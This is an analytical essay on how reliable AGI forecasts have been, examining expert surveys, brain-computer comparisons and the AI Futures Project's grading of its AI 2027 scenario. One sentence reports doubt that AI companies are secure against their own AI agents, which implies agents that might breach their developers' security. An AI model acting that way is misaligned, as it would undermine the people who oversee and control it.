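The AI Futures Project believes that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, but it calls this a best guess. Nobody can yet check whether this holds for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has come true, that most past forecasts were informal and vague, and that someone who accurately predicts next year's test scores may be poor at forecasting AGI.

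The main systematic study of old forecasts is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an AI expert gave it. It doesn't show that the experts' dates were wrong, since many of them were still in the future.

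Counting failed forecasts is also biased, because until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can have failed are those that were too early, such as a forecast of AGI by 1990. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said 2050 or 2090 will be proved wrong at once. Until then, the count makes people who expected AGI soon look worse than people who expected it late, whatever the quality of their reasoning.

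Forecasts of nearer events avoid this problem. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he wrote in 2021 about the following five years of AI, is the best-known successful forecast made by intuition. He cites it as a reason to trust his sense of where AI is heading. But it is one forecast by one person, and people remember it because it went well, so it has the same selection problem as the stories about Wright and Fermi. A story is also hard to grade, because readers decide afterwards how much a partly correct detail counts.

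Surveys of experts have fewer of these faults, since the organisers record every answer before the outcome is known. They suggest that intuition has recently been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. For example, the median forecast was that METR's 80% horizon would reach only 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If the best systems now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, their 80% horizon is already 7 to 10 hours. METR has changed its tasks since the forecast, so the comparison is rough, but that change is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

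Experts who underestimate test scores in these forecasts may still be right about AGI, because scores can rise faster than general ability if AI companies train their systems on work that resembles the tests. The underestimates are also correlated. One year of fast progress makes many forecasts too low at once, so a hundred underestimates in 2026 are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

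### The record of models

Moravec's 2010 is the only early date based on comparing computers with the brain that has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 are still ahead. When the AI Futures Project praises the three men's forecasts, it can only mean that the remaining dates are close to what many informed people now expect. That agreement is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it seems, because current forecasters who also extrapolate computing power will tend to reach similar dates even if the approach is mistaken.

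The three forecasters were also selected from everyone who has compared computers with brains. Moravec alone gave 2010, 2030 and 2040, for different machines or at different times, so an admirer could call him nearly right for almost any arrival date in those decades. Legg gave AGI by 2028 only a 50% chance, so his forecast will not be clearly wrong if that year passes without it.

These models may have succeeded partly because of their influence. They relied on computers getting steadily cheaper, as Moore's law describes. Sarma and colleagues recount that the chip industry used that law to set its targets, and quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AGI forecasts can be self-fulfilling in the same way if a near date attracts money and researchers.

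*AI 2027* can be graded on more points because it made dated predictions about many things. The AI Futures Project compares how far each measure has moved with how far it was predicted to move. In its first grading, it found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, the project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone reached after 20 months in the scenario would take about 27 months.

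The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the project changed its method between the two gradings. It dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began to estimate AI's help with research separately for public and internal systems. AI's help with research had also progressed much more slowly than the other measures, partly because the project now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than the scenario said. This revision by itself lowered the measured pace.

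The project listed what it got wrong as well as right. It judged the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate. In the scenario, the best Chinese AI was about six months behind the American leader, and the project measured a gap of about seven months. But the scenario also had the Chinese government merging its AI companies and prioritizing chip acquisition in mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. In the scenario, the leading company was secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved that rating, because they weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. Its largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in a survey of public concerns, though it wondered whether the survey was a good measure.

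The scenario's authors graded it themselves, and for some quantities, such as how much AI helps with research, they estimated both the predicted and the actual values. Independent graders might reach a different figure. Still, anyone can grade a published scenario with dates, which isn't possible with a general claim that AGI is near.

It is less clear that a good grade for *AI 2027* should be credited to its timelines model. Lifland told AXRP that the year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, before METR had published its trend. Kokotajlo had felt that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that much more training on long tasks might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark whose trend would reach its ceiling later than 2027. The group made its timelines model near the end of the project, when changing the story's dates would have been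 a lot of work. Lifland described the model as mainly an explanation of their reasoning, though he said it also shortened his own forecast. If the scenario's accuracy counts in favour of explicit models, it should count at least as much in favour of Kokotajlo's intuition.

The grade also covers only the part of the scenario that forecasters disagreed about least. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario describes AI that gets steadily better at coding and speeds up research moderately. Its most disputed claim is that AI then goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, during 2027. Someone who expected steady progress followed by a long plateau could have predicted 2025 and 2026 almost as well.
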